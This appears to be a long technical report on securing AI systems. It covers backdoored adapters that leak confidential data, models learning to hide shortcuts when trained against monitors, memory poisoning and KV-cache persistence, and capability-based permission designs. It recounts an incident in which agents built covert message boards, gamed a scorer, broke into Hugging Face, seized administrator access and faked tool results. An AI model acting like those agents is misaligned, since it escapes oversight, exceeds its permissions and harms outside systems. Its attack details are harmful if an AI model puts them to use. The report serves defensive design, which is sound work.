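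Only the training job needs permission to write weights to the server, but the grader that supplies rᵢ in the formula also influences how the weights change, without having access to them. So does whoever chooses the tasks. An agent that can edit the grading code can therefore change the model indirectly. This risk is real, since OpenAI reported that its agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. The next section covers that incident.

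People cannot approve each of these writes, because a training job that updates the server every five minutes makes 288 changes a day. It makes more sense to separate practice servers from the production servers that handle users' requests. The training job could then write to the practice servers as often as needed but have no rights over the production servers. When training ends, a separate release process would compute a fingerprint of the finished weights, two people would approve it, and the production servers would reject any file with a different fingerprint. Thiergart and colleagues already call for dual authorisation of critical operations on frontier models, and Google's measures for SL3 include preventing anyone from gaining access alone.

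### A backdoored adapter

In September 2026, Red Hat, a software company, reproduced an attack that Origin, a security team, first demonstrated. In the example, a drug company's research assistant runs on a trustworthy open model with a small adapter for the field's vocabulary. The adapter was a 35 MB file, trained on 270 examples in about six minutes on a consumer graphics card. It contained 8.8 million numbers, 1.75% as many as the model.

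Red Hat tested the model on four prompts, using a dummy email tool that sent nothing. Without the adapter, the model behaved properly on all four. With the adapter, it still wrote an ordinary email to a colleague and answered a public question correctly. The other two prompts contained confidential drug data, and in both cases the model used the tool to email the data to an outside address, then gave a normal-looking reply that did not mention the email. Because the trigger was the subject matter, there was no fixed phrase for a scanner to find.

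The attacker needed to get the file loaded. They could place it where the release process would pick it up or, on a server that allows loading at runtime, send a single request. After loading it at runtime, they could unload the adapter and leave no changed file behind.

Four prompts and a model of half a billion parameters do not show how reliable such a backdoor would be in a large assistant. Red Hat also sells the security products that it recommends. But the main defences do not depend on its products:

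- **Fixed versions:** The server's configuration names the exact fingerprint of an approved adapter, so a substituted file will not load.
- **Signing:** The server accepts only files that an authorised person has signed.
- **Provenance:** A signed record shows who trained the adapter, on which model and with what data.
- **Behavioural tests:** Before release, testers try prompts that contain fake confidential data and check what the model does with its tools.
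- **Network rules:** The system can send data only to approved addresses, so a leak fails even if the adapter gets through.

A signature proves who approved an adapter but doesn't prove that the adapter is safe. If the person who trained it also holds the signing key, that person can approve a backdoor alone. Red Hat's recommendations do not include a second approver, but the attack is a good reason to add one. The second approver should look at the training data as well as the file. Nearly half of the 270 examples taught the model to leak. A reader would notice this within minutes, but nobody could see it in the weights. Because a dishonest trainer might hand over a cleaned-up set of examples, the second approver should retrain the adapter from the recorded data and release that version. Retraining an adapter this small would take only a few more minutes.

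Red Hat argues that nobody can detect such a backdoor by scanning the file, and that operators should watch the model's actions instead. Reading the model's activations may also help. Mohsin and Rahman's probe almost perfectly separated agents with a collusive adapter from agents with an honest one. However, they knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, and an operator using a stranger's adapter would not.

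### When a monitor's score becomes a reward

A monitor can have read-only access and still change the weights if a developer uses its scores in training. Suppose the developer penalises answers that the monitor finds suspicious:

reward = task score − λ · monitor score

The model can earn a higher reward either by behaving better or by misbehaving in a way that the monitor fails to notice, and the formula does not distinguish between the two. If the monitor is a linear probe with weights w and the developer trains directly against its score, the quickest way to lower w·h is to move the activation h away from w, which may leave the behaviour that the probe used to detect unchanged.

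In October 2026, Google published an example of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

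Together, these numbers imply a larger change than any of them does alone. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 went unmentioned. If the 26% increase is an accurate count, there were 126 by the end, and about 46 went unmentioned, about four times as many. Anyone who judged the model by the vocabulary of its reasoning would have thought it had improved.

In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, which makes the penalty the likely cause. The run was small, was not part of any production model, and concerned written reasoning, so it is only indirect evidence about probes. But the same incentive applies to any signal a model can influence.

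The blogger thezvi argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should train a model only on its final output, and never on the method used to detect misbehavior. Training on that method teaches the model to defeat it, so the developer loses the method when it is most needed.

One objection is that the rule wastes useful information, because a developer who knows that a model is cheating and does nothing about it will release a model that cheats. thezvi's own summary of OpenAI's experiments is that models learn to hide their intentions under *sufficient* pressure, which suggests that light use of a monitor might be safe. Avoiding all pressure is also hard. In *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Hobbhahn describes a method that rewards only outcomes during reinforcement learning, but concedes that an earlier stage, in which the model learns from examples, still puts some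 pressure on its reasoning.

It matters how much a developer uses a monitor to select models. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, half of which have a hidden flaw, and a monitor that catches 90% of the flawed ones with no false alarms. Rejecting every model it flags leaves 55, of which 5 are flawed. The risk falls from 50% to 9%, so the monitor is worth using. Testing the 55 again with the same monitor would not find the 5, because they are the ones it misses. Using the monitor as a training reward applies the same kind of selection to every practice answer, perhaps millions of times, and the model can adapt between rounds.

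A developer can also act on a monitor's alarm without training against it. If the monitor shows that a model cheats on certain tasks, the developer can repair the tasks so that cheating no longer earns a higher reward, and keep the monitor's output out of the reward. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) presents a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Developers could use methods like this to measure how much pressure a given use of a monitor exerts, which they now mostly have to guess.

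The operator should divide monitors into two groups. The training job may receive scores from the first group, and the operator should assume that those monitors' readings will become less reliable. The training job should receive nothing from the second group, neither scores nor weights, and the people who design the rewards should see that group's results only at agreed points, such as before a release. At least one monitor in the second group should read activations, since the Gemini case shows how quickly written reasoning can stop being informative.

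### AI research agents and their successors

AI companies increasingly use agents to do AI research, and some of that work shapes the next model. Google's October report finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though some parts of the work are becoming automated with people still involved. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) explains that Google treats its internal agents as possible insider threats and grants them permissions based on their verified behaviour.

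Thiergart and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which AI models run experiments in confined environments outside the weight enclaves. An agent could test an idea on a small model but could not access the frontier weights. They have not yet written any rules specifically for misaligned models, though they plan to.

An agent with no access to the weights can still change a successor model by writing its practice tasks, training data or grading code. This may not take much data. Red Hat cites research by Anthropic and UK AISI in which about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, regardless of the model's size. Restricting access to the weights also does not protect the company's methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation can be enough to pass on some research ideas, so a cap on outgoing data will not stop them from leaking.

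A cautious division of rights might look like this:

| Part of the work | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on small models | train, change and delete its own copies | the agent, on isolated machines |
| Training code and data for the successor | propose changes | a reviewer who did not write them |
| Rewards and grading code | propose changes | two people |
| Held-out monitors | nothing | people outside the training team |
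| Release of new weights | nothing | two people |

Such limits slow research, and the delay will grow as agents do more of the work. A person who has to approve hundreds of changes a day will stop reading them. Having another model review the changes helps with the volume, but a copy of the agent that wrote the code is likely to miss the same faults. It seems better to let agents work freely on small experiments and reserve human review for decisions about rewards, data sources and release, which are fewer and matter more. As long as people are still involved in most of the work, as Google reports, these approvals should slow research only slightly.

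Permissions based on verified behaviour suit ordinary tasks, where mistakes soon become visible and somebody can correct the agent. In Google's review of a million coding tasks, most flagged events came from misunderstanding or overeagerness rather than hostile intent. When an agent trains a successor, however, a flaw may appear only in the next model, after the agent has built up a good record. By then the flawed model may itself be writing training code, so a good record on everyday work is weak grounds for giving an agent control over rewards.

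## Shared memory that agents can read and write

An agent can influence later agents by leaving a note where they will read it, without changing any weights. Long-term memory is designed to carry information from one session to the next, so it allows this kind of influence. Other shared stores can allow it unintentionally, as OpenAI discovered in 2026.

### How a stored note reaches a model

When the coding assistant finishes a task, it can save what it learned as short notes, such as "the export tests need the staging database". In the system that Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, describe, a language model writes each note as a key, which identifies the subject, and a value, which holds the content. Another model turns the key into a vector kᵢ. In a later session, the software turns the new question into a vector q and scores every note:

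score = cos(q, kᵢ)

The software then adds the highest-scoring notes to the prompt, where the model processes them like any other text. Unless the software labels the notes, the model cannot identify who wrote them or why.

An agent may read a note that another agent wrote months earlier while working for a different user. Any agent that can write to the store can therefore influence every later agent whose questions resemble its notes. The delay makes this influence hard to notice, because a monitor that watches only one of the two sessions sees either an agent saving a note or an agent following what looks like established practice.

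According to the 2026 survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, current frameworks either share all memory, which leaks private information, or give each agent its own store, which stops agents from learning from each other. Collaborative Memory is an attempt at something in between.

### Permissions that change over time

Rezazadeh and colleagues divide memory into private notes, which only the user they came from can retrieve, and shared notes. Permissions form a graph that links users to the agents they may call, and agents to the resources they may use, such as databases and tools. An administrator can add or remove links at any time. Each note carries a permanent record of when it was created and which user, agents and resources contributed to it.

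When agent a works for user u at time t, it may retrieve note m only if

A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)

A(m) is the set of agents that contributed to the note, and A(u, t) is the set of agents that the user may call now. R(m) is the set of resources used to produce the note, and R(a, t) is the set that the agent may use now. The user must be allowed to call every agent in A(m), and the agent must be allowed to use every resource in R(m).

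Suppose a company has a support agent and a repair agent. Ana asks the support agent why exports fail. The agent checks the customer database and saves a shared note: "Exports fail for customers with two accounts." Ben then asks the repair agent to fix the exports.

| Situation | Agents Ben may call | Resources the repair agent may use | Does Ben's agent get the note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | support, repair | code, customer database | yes |
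| Tuesday, if Ben loses the support agent | repair | code, customer database | no |
| Tuesday, if the repair agent loses the database | support, repair | code | no |

The system applies the test at every retrieval, so nobody has to find or delete the note. Ana can still get it through the support agent.

However, Ben keeps whatever the repair agent told him on Monday. The repair agent may also have saved its own note, such as "check for duplicate accounts before exporting". If that note's provenance lists only the repair agent and the code, the note passes both tests on Tuesday, and Ben gets the information the administrator meant to withdraw. A new note should therefore inherit the provenance of every note its author had read. The drawback is that notes become harder to share with each generation.

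Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the system with five simulated users who asked questions about news articles. With fully shared memory, average accuracy stayed above 90%, only slightly better than with separate memories. Sharing memory improved efficiency more. When half of the questions overlapped between users, agents made up to 61% fewer calls to databases and other resources.

In another test, they added permissions step by step and then withdrew them, asking the same 100 science questions at every stage. Accuracy rose and then fell. Since the store probably already held answers to many of these questions, the fall suggests that the filter withheld them, though the tests were small. A language model also rewrote notes before storage to remove private details, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that such models can sometimes break the rules. Any detail the model misses becomes available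 to everyone who has permission to read the note.

### Poisoned notes

The retrieval test checks only whether a reader has permission to see a note, so it doesn't catch false ones. If the coding assistant saves a false "fact" from a malicious web page, everyone with the right permissions can still retrieve it. Nguyen and colleagues list this kind of poisoning through shared databases among the threats for which existing security frameworks offer few established countermeasures.

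The damage depends partly on how a model reacts to the planted text. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, measured this with seven open models. Each had to send a confidential file to the finance desk after reading text that named a different recipient. The text came from a retrieved document, a tool or a user's message, and ranged from a neutral statement to a direct command. In 25 of 63 combinations of model, source and wording, the model sent the file to the attacker's address. Two models did so every time, and three never did.

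Planted notes worked in 7 of 21 cases when written as neutral statements and in 10 of 21 when written as commands. A filter that looks only for instructions would miss many harmful notes. The experiment began after the planted text had reached the model, so it does not show how often a real system would save such a note or retrieve it later.

Some defences limit how far a bad note can spread. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory system that enforces privacy in the search index, so a search for one user cannot return another user's private notes. A poisoned private note then affects only one person's sessions, provided the system classified it correctly. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats whether a note becomes shared as a separate decision from who may read it. A record of each note's source helps with the clean-up, since an operator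 who learns that a page was malicious can look for every note that came from it, but only if the record names the page and not just "web browser".

### When deleted text survives in the cache

Deleting a harmful text may not undo its influence if the application keeps a KV cache that the model computed while the text was present. In Zhang and Yang's main experiment, an agent read the planted text while exploring a possible plan. The application then rejected the plan and removed it from the transcript, but kept the session's cache to save time. At the next step, the application sent the model only new text, and the model still attended to the cached keys and values of the deleted text.

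To isolate the cache's effect, Zhang and Yang gave the model the same new tokens with either the old cache or a clean one.

| What the model worked from | File sent to the attacker |
|---|---|
| planted text still in the prompt | 25 of 63 |
| text deleted, old cache kept | 25 of 63 |
| text deleted, old cache kept, with a warning to distrust rejected content | 14 of 45 |
| text deleted, cache rebuilt | 0 of 63 |

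Deleting the text without clearing the cache made no difference. Zhang and Yang tested the warning on five of the models, which had sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 45 cases without it. The warning did not help one of the most vulnerable models. When Zhang and Yang replaced the planted words in the rejected plan with the same number of neutral words, all 25 failures disappeared, so the content of the deleted text caused the failures, not the length of the cache.

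The problem also occurred with the rollback feature of LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents. LangGraph correctly restored the earlier transcript, but it does not guarantee the state of the model's cache. A developer could not have found the problem by checking the transcript.

The application can repair the session's cache by rebuilding it from the remaining text, cutting it back to the point before the rejected plan, or restoring a saved copy. For a server with 64 tenants, Zhang and Yang estimate that repairing one session takes about 0.1 seconds of computation, compared with 6.5 seconds to rebuild everyone's cache. vLLM's prefix cache avoids this problem because it reuses a block only when the new request contains the matching text. Applications that keep a session's cache themselves are at risk. Zhang and Yang could not determine whether commercial providers' hidden caches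 are affected.

Cutting the cache back works when the unwanted text is at the end. An outdated record in the middle is harder to remove, because the model computed later entries with the record still in context. *Positions Are Not Facts* reports an experiment that hid such records from the models' attention. In a task about quantities, all eight models then favoured the new value more strongly, but six stopped giving complete answers.

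This will matter more if developers use caches as long-term memory. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes keeping the caches of a personal assistant's past sessions alongside the text. Deleting a cache would leave the text readable, so erasing a conversation requires deleting the cache, the text and any notes derived from them. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark of memory shared by several people, includes tests of whether deleted information can be recovered. It found a consistent tension between keeping memory useful, controlling access and honouring deletion requests.

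### The message board at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI's agents turned a store of software packages, run on a program called Artifactory, into a shared memory. OpenAI let agents in isolated test environments install software from the store through a shared login, without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in training left a note there on May 12 asking others for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and began to reply.

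OpenAI later found that unauthorised communication often began when an agent saved something as external memory for its own use. Another agent would come across it and infer that other agents were present.

Agents used the store so heavily that it failed on July 4. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads and rebuilt the store, which also erased the message board. On July 8, agents created a new board in the rebuilt store by writing messages in folder names. OpenAI had trained the model behind these agents while the earlier board was in use, and it found that training had rewarded improvised communication. That habit was already in the weights, so wiping the store could not remove it.

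Two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated what happened next. They spent six days at OpenAI working with data the company supplied, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13.

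The agents were taking a hacking test in which some tasks were apparently impossible. They used the board to look for ways to fool the automated scorer. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They broke into production servers and obtained private data. METR concluded that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

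Messages on the board also changed what individual agents were willing to do. One agent hesitated because it recognised that attacking Hugging Face was unauthorised. Another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission, although the second had no authority to give it. Some agents read the board and refused to take part.

On July 19, agents based on a different model found signing keys and code that the earlier activity had left in a part of the store that anyone could read. They used these to regain administrator access, without needing to contact the agents that had left them. OpenAI reports that the agents then took control of a research cluster and obtained login tokens for the service that stores the company's passwords and keys. They also set up public network connections that may have exposed some internal systems to the internet.

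### Why any shared store is a channel

Two agents can communicate through any store that both can read and write, whatever its intended purpose. A designer who wants to isolate agents has to check every store they share, including package caches, log folders and test databases, as well as anything labelled "memory".

An operation that looks like a read can have effects that others can detect. METR found that agents first noticed each other through traces of package downloads in the store, so requesting a package was, in effect, also a write. The same is true of the prefix cache described earlier, because a request changes how quickly the server answers the next one.

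Removing the shared login did not close the channel at OpenAI, because the requests that created the new board needed no login. Restoring an agent's memory to an earlier state did not close it either, because the agent's messages stayed on the board. A safer arrangement would give each isolated agent its own copy of the packages and discard the copy when the agent finishes. This takes more storage but removes the shared place to write. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the research environment.

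### Shared or separate memory

The case for sharing memory is strongest when agents work on the same project. Sharing can save them a lot of repeated work, as Rezazadeh and colleagues' results show. A shared store can also give overseers a record of what agents told each other. METR's investigators, for example, relied on a copy of the OpenAI board to reconstruct events.

But the record was available before the attack, and nobody acted on it in time. One team at OpenAI had seen an agent use the board in late May. On June 27, responders linked suspicious network activity to the board, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. An operator should count a shared store as helping oversight only if a person or monitor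 regularly reads it.

The memory store's own software should log every read and write, and the agents must also be unable to alter that log. METR found faked tool results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The cases it noticed were small tests, but the technique could have hidden more.

OpenAI believes that its agents learned to improvise channels partly because it had trained them to collaborate through an official tool. Giving agents an official shared memory may therefore make them more likely to build a secret one. The official memory is easier to monitor, but the operator still has to close the other channels agents could use.

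Agents with unrelated tasks should have separate stores, especially during tests or when they serve different customers. A useful compromise for teams is the shared workspace described in *Shared Selective Persistent Memory for Agentic LLM Systems* (2026), which keeps settings and finished work but no conversations or tool logs. Owners control the workspace, stewards can edit it, and viewers can use it without changing the original. Omitting conversations and logs exposes less private information but also removes much of what an investigator would need, so the operator should keep full logs elsewhere and restrict who can read them.

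A monitor needs its own memory, which the agents it watches cannot write to. Otherwise, an agent could leave a note that a certain kind of alarm is always false, and the monitor might retrieve that note when such an alarm is real.

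## Designing permissions with capabilities and information-flow rules

One OpenAI agent joined the attack on Hugging Face after another posted "GO", although the sender had no authority to approve anything. Any agent that can send messages can write one that sounds like permission. A system can instead require a capability, which is an unforgeable access token that names an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. Operating-system designers developed the idea in the 1960s, and in 2026 several researchers applied it to the tools that AI agents use. Their systems do not cover activations or weights, but the same method could control which component may read a particular layer of a model.

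### Capability lists

*Early Capability Architectures* traces the word "capability" to 1966, when Dennis and Van Horn of MIT used it in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations*. In their design, a trusted program called the supervisor keeps a list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry points to an object, such as a block of memory, and records whether the computation may read it, write it, execute it or do some combination of these. Programs refer to objects by their position in the list, so a program cannot name an object that isn't on its list. When a program asks to write to entry 3, for example, the supervisor looks up entry 3 in that program's own list.

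A program can grant one of its capability-list entries to another program that it controls, with fewer rights than it has. For example, it might let the other program run a piece of code but not read it. The "grant" instruction cannot pass on a right that the granting program lacks, and "ungrant" removes the entry. Dennis and Van Horn also describe protected entry points, which work much like the protected subsystems in the first section. A protected routine runs with its own capability list, so a monitor could hold a capability to call a probe without one for the activations.

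Some later systems represent a capability as a secret number instead. Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, describes one in which each object has an unguessable random number, and anyone who knows the number can use the object. This is risky with language models, because an attacker can use prompt injection to ask a model to repeat anything in its context. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, notes that classical systems trust a program to hold its own credentials and argues that AI agents should not be trusted to do so. Dennis and Van Horn's lists avoid the problem because software outside the model can keep the list and show the model only "entry 3", which is useless to an agent with a different list.

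### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in its own directory, so the company had given it permission to write to any file there, including the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

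The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate which it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. With capabilities, the user would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

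A probe plug-in on an inference server could fail in the same way. The plug-in runs inside the server, so it can read every request in the batch. Suppose it scores any request whose number a caller supplies. A compromised tool could then send the number of another user's request, and the plug-in would use its own access to compute and return the score. If callers had to present a capability instead of a number, the tool could get scores only for requests it already had a right to access.

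An access list on the activations would not prevent this, because the plug-in that reads them is on the list. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, describe another weakness of access lists. Each list has to name everyone who may use an object, so administrators prefer broad identities that rarely change, such as user accounts. An agent system may create dozens of subagents in an hour. If they all run under one account, the subagent that reads a malicious page has the same rights as the one that edits the code.

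Restricting access by network position is even less precise. Under vLLM's defaults, any program that can connect to the server can request a weight update, whatever its job is.

### Passing on less and taking it back

Attenuation means passing on a capability with fewer rights than one holds. A common method is to put a small program, called a forwarder, between the recipient and the object. The forwarder passes on some requests and refuses others. Miller describes a caretaker, which is a forwarder that can be switched off to revoke access. Suppose an investigator needs to question an activation oracle about one case. The operator gives the investigator a capability for a caretaker instead of the oracle, and keeps control of the off switch. When the case closes, the operator switches the caretaker off, and the capability the investigator still holds stops working.

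The access a capability gives can end, even though nobody can take the capability itself away from its holder. Miller and colleagues make this point in response to the common belief that nobody can revoke a capability.

A simple forwarder can't fully revoke access if the object behind it gives out direct references. If the oracle's debugging mode returned a live link to the server's activation buffer, the investigator could keep using the link after the operator turned the forwarder off. Miller's remedy is a "membrane", which puts a forwarder around every capability that passes through it and connects them all to one switch. A membrane lets plain data, such as an array of activations, through unchanged, because an operator can't revoke what the recipient has already learned.

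Miller also distinguishes permission, which covers what a component may do directly, from authority, which includes what it can bring about through others. Suppose a monitor may read activations and will answer any question an agent asks about them. The agent has no permission to read the activations, but it can learn what is in them by asking the monitor. The access matrix shows only permissions, so a reviewer could approve every cell and miss this indirect access.

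### Capability systems for agents' tools

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) puts a permission check between an agent and its tools. When the agent proposes a call, a policy engine outside the model decides whether to issue a signed capability for it. The capability names the agent, session, action, resource and stated purpose, and limits how long it lasts and how many times it can be used. A separate gateway checks the capability before the tool runs. In a sample policy for a bank, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once.

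The engine also checks where important arguments came from. It blocks a payment if the recipient appears only in a document the agent has read, and not in the user's request. An agent can delegate a capability to another agent in the same session, but only for the same action and resource, and with no more time or uses than it has.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on two sets of prompt injection attacks with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4:

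| Test and model | Successful attacks, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% |

Suresh and Gao ran each test once. When nobody attacked, AgentCap lowered task completion by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points because it refused some legitimate calls. Some of the remaining attacks only tried to change the model's written answer, which a check on tools cannot prevent. Others used an argument or a source of text that the policy had left unprotected. The zeros therefore depend on the policy covering the right arguments. Suresh and Gao wrote their policy from descriptions of the tools and tasks in the tests, but they fixed it before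 running the tests.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. With the default settings, an agent loses write access after two anomalies, such as refused calls, and all access after three. This restricts an agent that repeatedly tries to exceed its permissions, but it might also let an attacker cut off an honest agent's access by tricking it into proposing three forbidden calls.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) focuses on agents that pass work to other agents. Its capabilities also list which kinds of data an agent may move and where it may send them. In the paper's example, an agent summarizing a confidential contract asks a worker to format the result. A clause in the contract contains an instruction for the worker to send the restrictive terms to an outside address. The worker's capability allows it to send text only to the user, so the system blocks the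 transfer.

Revoking a capability in DelegateGuard also revokes every capability derived from it, which helps when a worker starts after the user has cancelled the task. In five tests of such late starts, DelegateGuard blocked every late action, while a simple list of allowed destinations let them all through.

In longer conversations between Qwen2.5-7B agents, private data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 of 45 with it. All of those nine leaks went through code repository review comments, which the agents were allowed to write and outsiders could read.

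*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) separates what an agent can ask for from what it may do. An agent can learn skills, write its own tools and start child agents without gaining new rights over anything that already exists. The system labels data by sensitivity and integrity. When an agent combines data from several sources, the result gets the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity among them. To send the result anywhere, the agent needs both a capability for the operation and a destination cleared for that label. For some destinations, a person can approve a single release of one exact piece of data.

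Zhang's system completed all 33 tasks in its main evaluation, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals. It also safely completed all 12 runs of a test workflow with a real model. Both samples are small, and Zhang presents the results as describing the tested setup, not as general rates.

### An illustration: the right to one probe's score

The following hypothetical design applies these ideas to internal state. In the coding assistant, the monitor needs one probe's score, at one layer, for one session, to check whether the main model is acting on a planted instruction.

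| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Holder | the monitor |
| Object | the main model's activations at layer 12 in session 4187 |
| Operations | receive the score of probe P, or only an alarm |
| Probe | the fingerprint of P's approved weights |
| Model version | fingerprints of the weights and adapters on which developers tested P |
| Budget | 200 results, one per message |
| Expiry | 10 minutes |
| Delegation | one step |

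A small policy service, separate from the inference server, issues and signs the capability when the session starts. The server has only the key for checking signatures, so an intruder there cannot create capabilities that other servers would accept. The monitor cannot choose the probe, because that would let it reconstruct the activations from the scores.

Noyan proposes banning some combinations of rights even when each right is reasonable alone, such as letting the same agent access model weights and make internet connections. Similarly, the policy service could refuse to give raw activations to any component that can contact outside addresses.

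The server should check the capability once, when a request arrives, and store the result as a bit in a table. Checking signatures every time the model generates a piece of text would be too slow. One check took about 80 microseconds in AgentCap, so checking a batch of 256 requests one after another would add about 20 milliseconds to every step. ORIGAMI, the serving tool for probes and steering, already keeps a bit for each pair of request and application. A table with a bit for every combination of 256 requests, 60 layers and 10 components would take about 19 kB. The server then runs P wherever the monitor's bit is set and sends the monitor the score, while the activations stay in GPU memory.

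Suppose the monitor delegates part of the work to a helper that only needs to know when the score is above 0.9. The monitor gives it a weaker capability that covers only alarms, allows up to 50 messages, expires after two minutes and cannot be delegated further. DelegateGuard's rule would allow this change from scores to alarms because a child capability can have fewer operations than its parent, but AgentCap's would not because it requires the action to stay the same. The server should subtract the helper's 50 messages from the monitor's 200. Otherwise the monitor could create many helpers and receive far more results than its own limit allows.

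To revoke the capability, the operator tells the server to clear the capability's bits and those of every capability derived from it. Marking the capability as invalid would not be enough, because the server checks the signature only when the request arrives. Loading a different adapter should also clear the bits, since adapters often make probes unreliable.

An agent might exploit expiry by waiting until the monitor's ten minutes are over. If the monitor loses its capability during a session, the server should alert the gateway that controls the agent's tools, and the gateway should hold all tool calls until the policy service issues a new capability.

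### What current servers lack

Existing tools have some of the necessary parts, such as ORIGAMI's table of bits, but the serving plug-ins generally do not check a caller's rights. A server would need to accept a capability with each request for internal state, check it, track revocations and log each use.

Separating the components inside the server would be harder. According to Miller, capabilities work within a single program only if the programming language prevents code from forging references, accessing another object's private data or communicating through shared global variables. Ordinary Python prevents none of this, so a malicious vLLM plug-in could read the activations without presenting a capability.

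The server could run plug-ins in separate processes, or accept only small programs in a restricted language that a compiler can check. ORIGAMI's compiler already checks where an application reads and writes, so it might be a good place to add permission checks.

Hardy warns that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes did more harm than good because the resulting systems had the disadvantages of both. A clear example would be a server that requires a capability for a single score but accepts weight updates from anyone on the network.

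### Confidentiality and integrity rules for monitors

Capabilities control who may use an object. Information-flow rules also control where the information may go afterwards. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known rules for confidentiality in the 1970s, for military computers. Kenneth Biba then reversed them to protect integrity. Let C be the confidentiality level of a component s or an object o, and I its integrity level:

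| Model | s may read o if | s may write o if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula | C(s) ≥ C(o) | C(o) ≥ C(s) |
| Biba | I(o) ≥ I(s) | I(s) ≥ I(o) |

Bell-LaPadula's rule for writing, called the *-property, stops a program that has read a secret from copying it into a less secret file. Biba's rule for reading stops a trusted program from relying on untrustworthy data. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, dispute earlier arguments that capability systems cannot enforce the *-property, so an operator can combine capabilities with information-flow rules.

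The coding assistant's main model reads the user's private files, so its activations are confidential. Under Bell-LaPadula, a monitor that reads them must also have confidential clearance and may not write to anything at a lower level. It could report only to people and programs with the same clearance, so even an alarm on an ordinary dashboard would break the rule. In practice, the operator has to allow an exception for the monitor's verdict.

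Biba's rules cause the opposite difficulty. The subagent's activations come from a stranger's web page, so their integrity is low. The monitor needs high integrity because the operator relies on it to stop the assistant. Strict Biba therefore forbids the monitor from reading the material it is supposed to check. The rule guards against a real danger, since a language model that reads the page to look for planted instructions may follow one. A common relaxation lets the monitor read the page but lowers its integrity to match, which makes its verdicts no more trustworthy than the page.

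A linear probe is a good candidate for an exception to Biba's rule because it can only return a number. A malicious page may cause a wrong score, but it cannot make the probe send an email or change a file. It could make a language model with tools do either. Under Biba's model, simple, fixed readers are therefore better suited to automatic decisions. An activation oracle or a language-model monitor can still be useful, but it should have no tools and should report to a person.

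The operator can also limit the effect of a verdict. Agent libOS includes an optional classifier that can call for human review or block an automatic approval, but cannot grant a missing permission. A monitor could similarly pause the assistant when its score is high, without granting any permissions when the score is low. An attacker who fooled the monitor would prevent the pause but gain no new permissions.

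Strict labels can also stop an agent from doing its job. When the main model reads the subagent's summary, its activations take on the web page's low integrity, and so does the patch it writes. Agent libOS keeps such a label even when the model appears to have ignored the source. If the code repository accepts only high-integrity changes, it will reject any bug fix the assistant writes after reading about the bug online. Someone with the authority to raise the patch's integrity has to do so first, for example after reading the patch and running the tests.

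### Leaks through a monitor's verdict

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) examines how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without letting it pass the data to the program's owner. The program might leave the data in a temporary file or encode it in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could also signal through a covert channel, a route not intended for communication, by varying how heavily it loads the computer.

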